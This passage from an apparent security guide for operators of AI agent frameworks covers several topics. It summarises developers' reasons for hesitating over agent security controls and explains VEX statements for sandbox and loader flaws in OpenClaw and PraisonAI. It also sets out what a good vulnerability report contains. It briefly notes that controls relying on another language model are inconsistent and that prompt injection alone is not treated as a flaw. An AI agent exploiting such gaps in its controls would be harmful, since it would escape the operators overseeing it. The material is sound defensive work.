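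The developers had practical reasons to hesitate. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work that controls require, 12 the loss of performance, and nine a lack of time. Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because they relied on another language model. Ten said they struggled to assess the risks, partly because they had no reliable examples of correct behaviour.

Giving up adaptability for security is often more worthwhile than it sounds, because a fixed workflow has fewer routes to attack and an operator can test most of them. Having a person confirm the agent's actions keeps more of its flexibility but relies on that person paying attention every time.

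The study is a limited guide to industry practice. All the developers worked at one company and had experience of addressing such risks, and the researchers recorded what the developers reported doing without checking whether it worked. The developers also built their own products, so they could change code that an operator can't.

### VEX statements and requests for a fix

A scanner will keep reporting a flaw that an operator has already assessed unless the assessment is recorded in a form that software can read, such as a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement. A VEX statement names a product and a flaw and gives one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. "Not affected" needs a reason, for example that the vulnerable code is absent or never runs. Maintainers usually publish these statements for their own products, but operators can write their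 own for their scanners to use.

For example, an OpenClaw installation that never uses the OpenShell sandbox could mark the two Claw Chain file flaws "not affected", because the vulnerable code doesn't run. That becomes false if someone turns OpenShell on, so the check on that setting belongs with the other regression tests. The PraisonAI flaw in the sample entry should stay "affected", with a note on the controls, because the container limits the harm but the loader can still run.

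VEX is different from a machine-readable advisory, although the two can share a format. CERT/CC publishes its CrewAI note in CSAF, a standard format that can also carry VEX statements. The note describes the flaws, but readers can't tell from it whether a particular company's agents have the code tool switched on.

To get the flaw itself removed, the operator has to persuade the maintainers. One developer in the interview study depended on a tool from another team, whose code contained a vulnerability that was "not a priority for them", so the developer's team had to look for workarounds. A good report makes the fix cheaper for whoever has to write it. It should go through the project's private security channel and include:

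- the exact version, configuration and operating system
- the rule that the software breaks, and where the documentation promises it
- the harmless check, with its positive control and the results on each version tested
- who can reach the flaw, and what they gain that they didn't already have
- any other code that seems to make the same mistake
- the workaround in use, and the ordinary work it prevents

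For OpenClaw, the fourth item often decides the outcome because its maintainers don't treat prompt injection alone as a flaw. If the operator can write a fix, it is better to send it with the check as an automated test, so the maintainers can run that test before every release. The operator should also ask the maintainers to name the fixed version in the advisory, which would have kept CrewAI's users from guessing wrong about 1.11.0.
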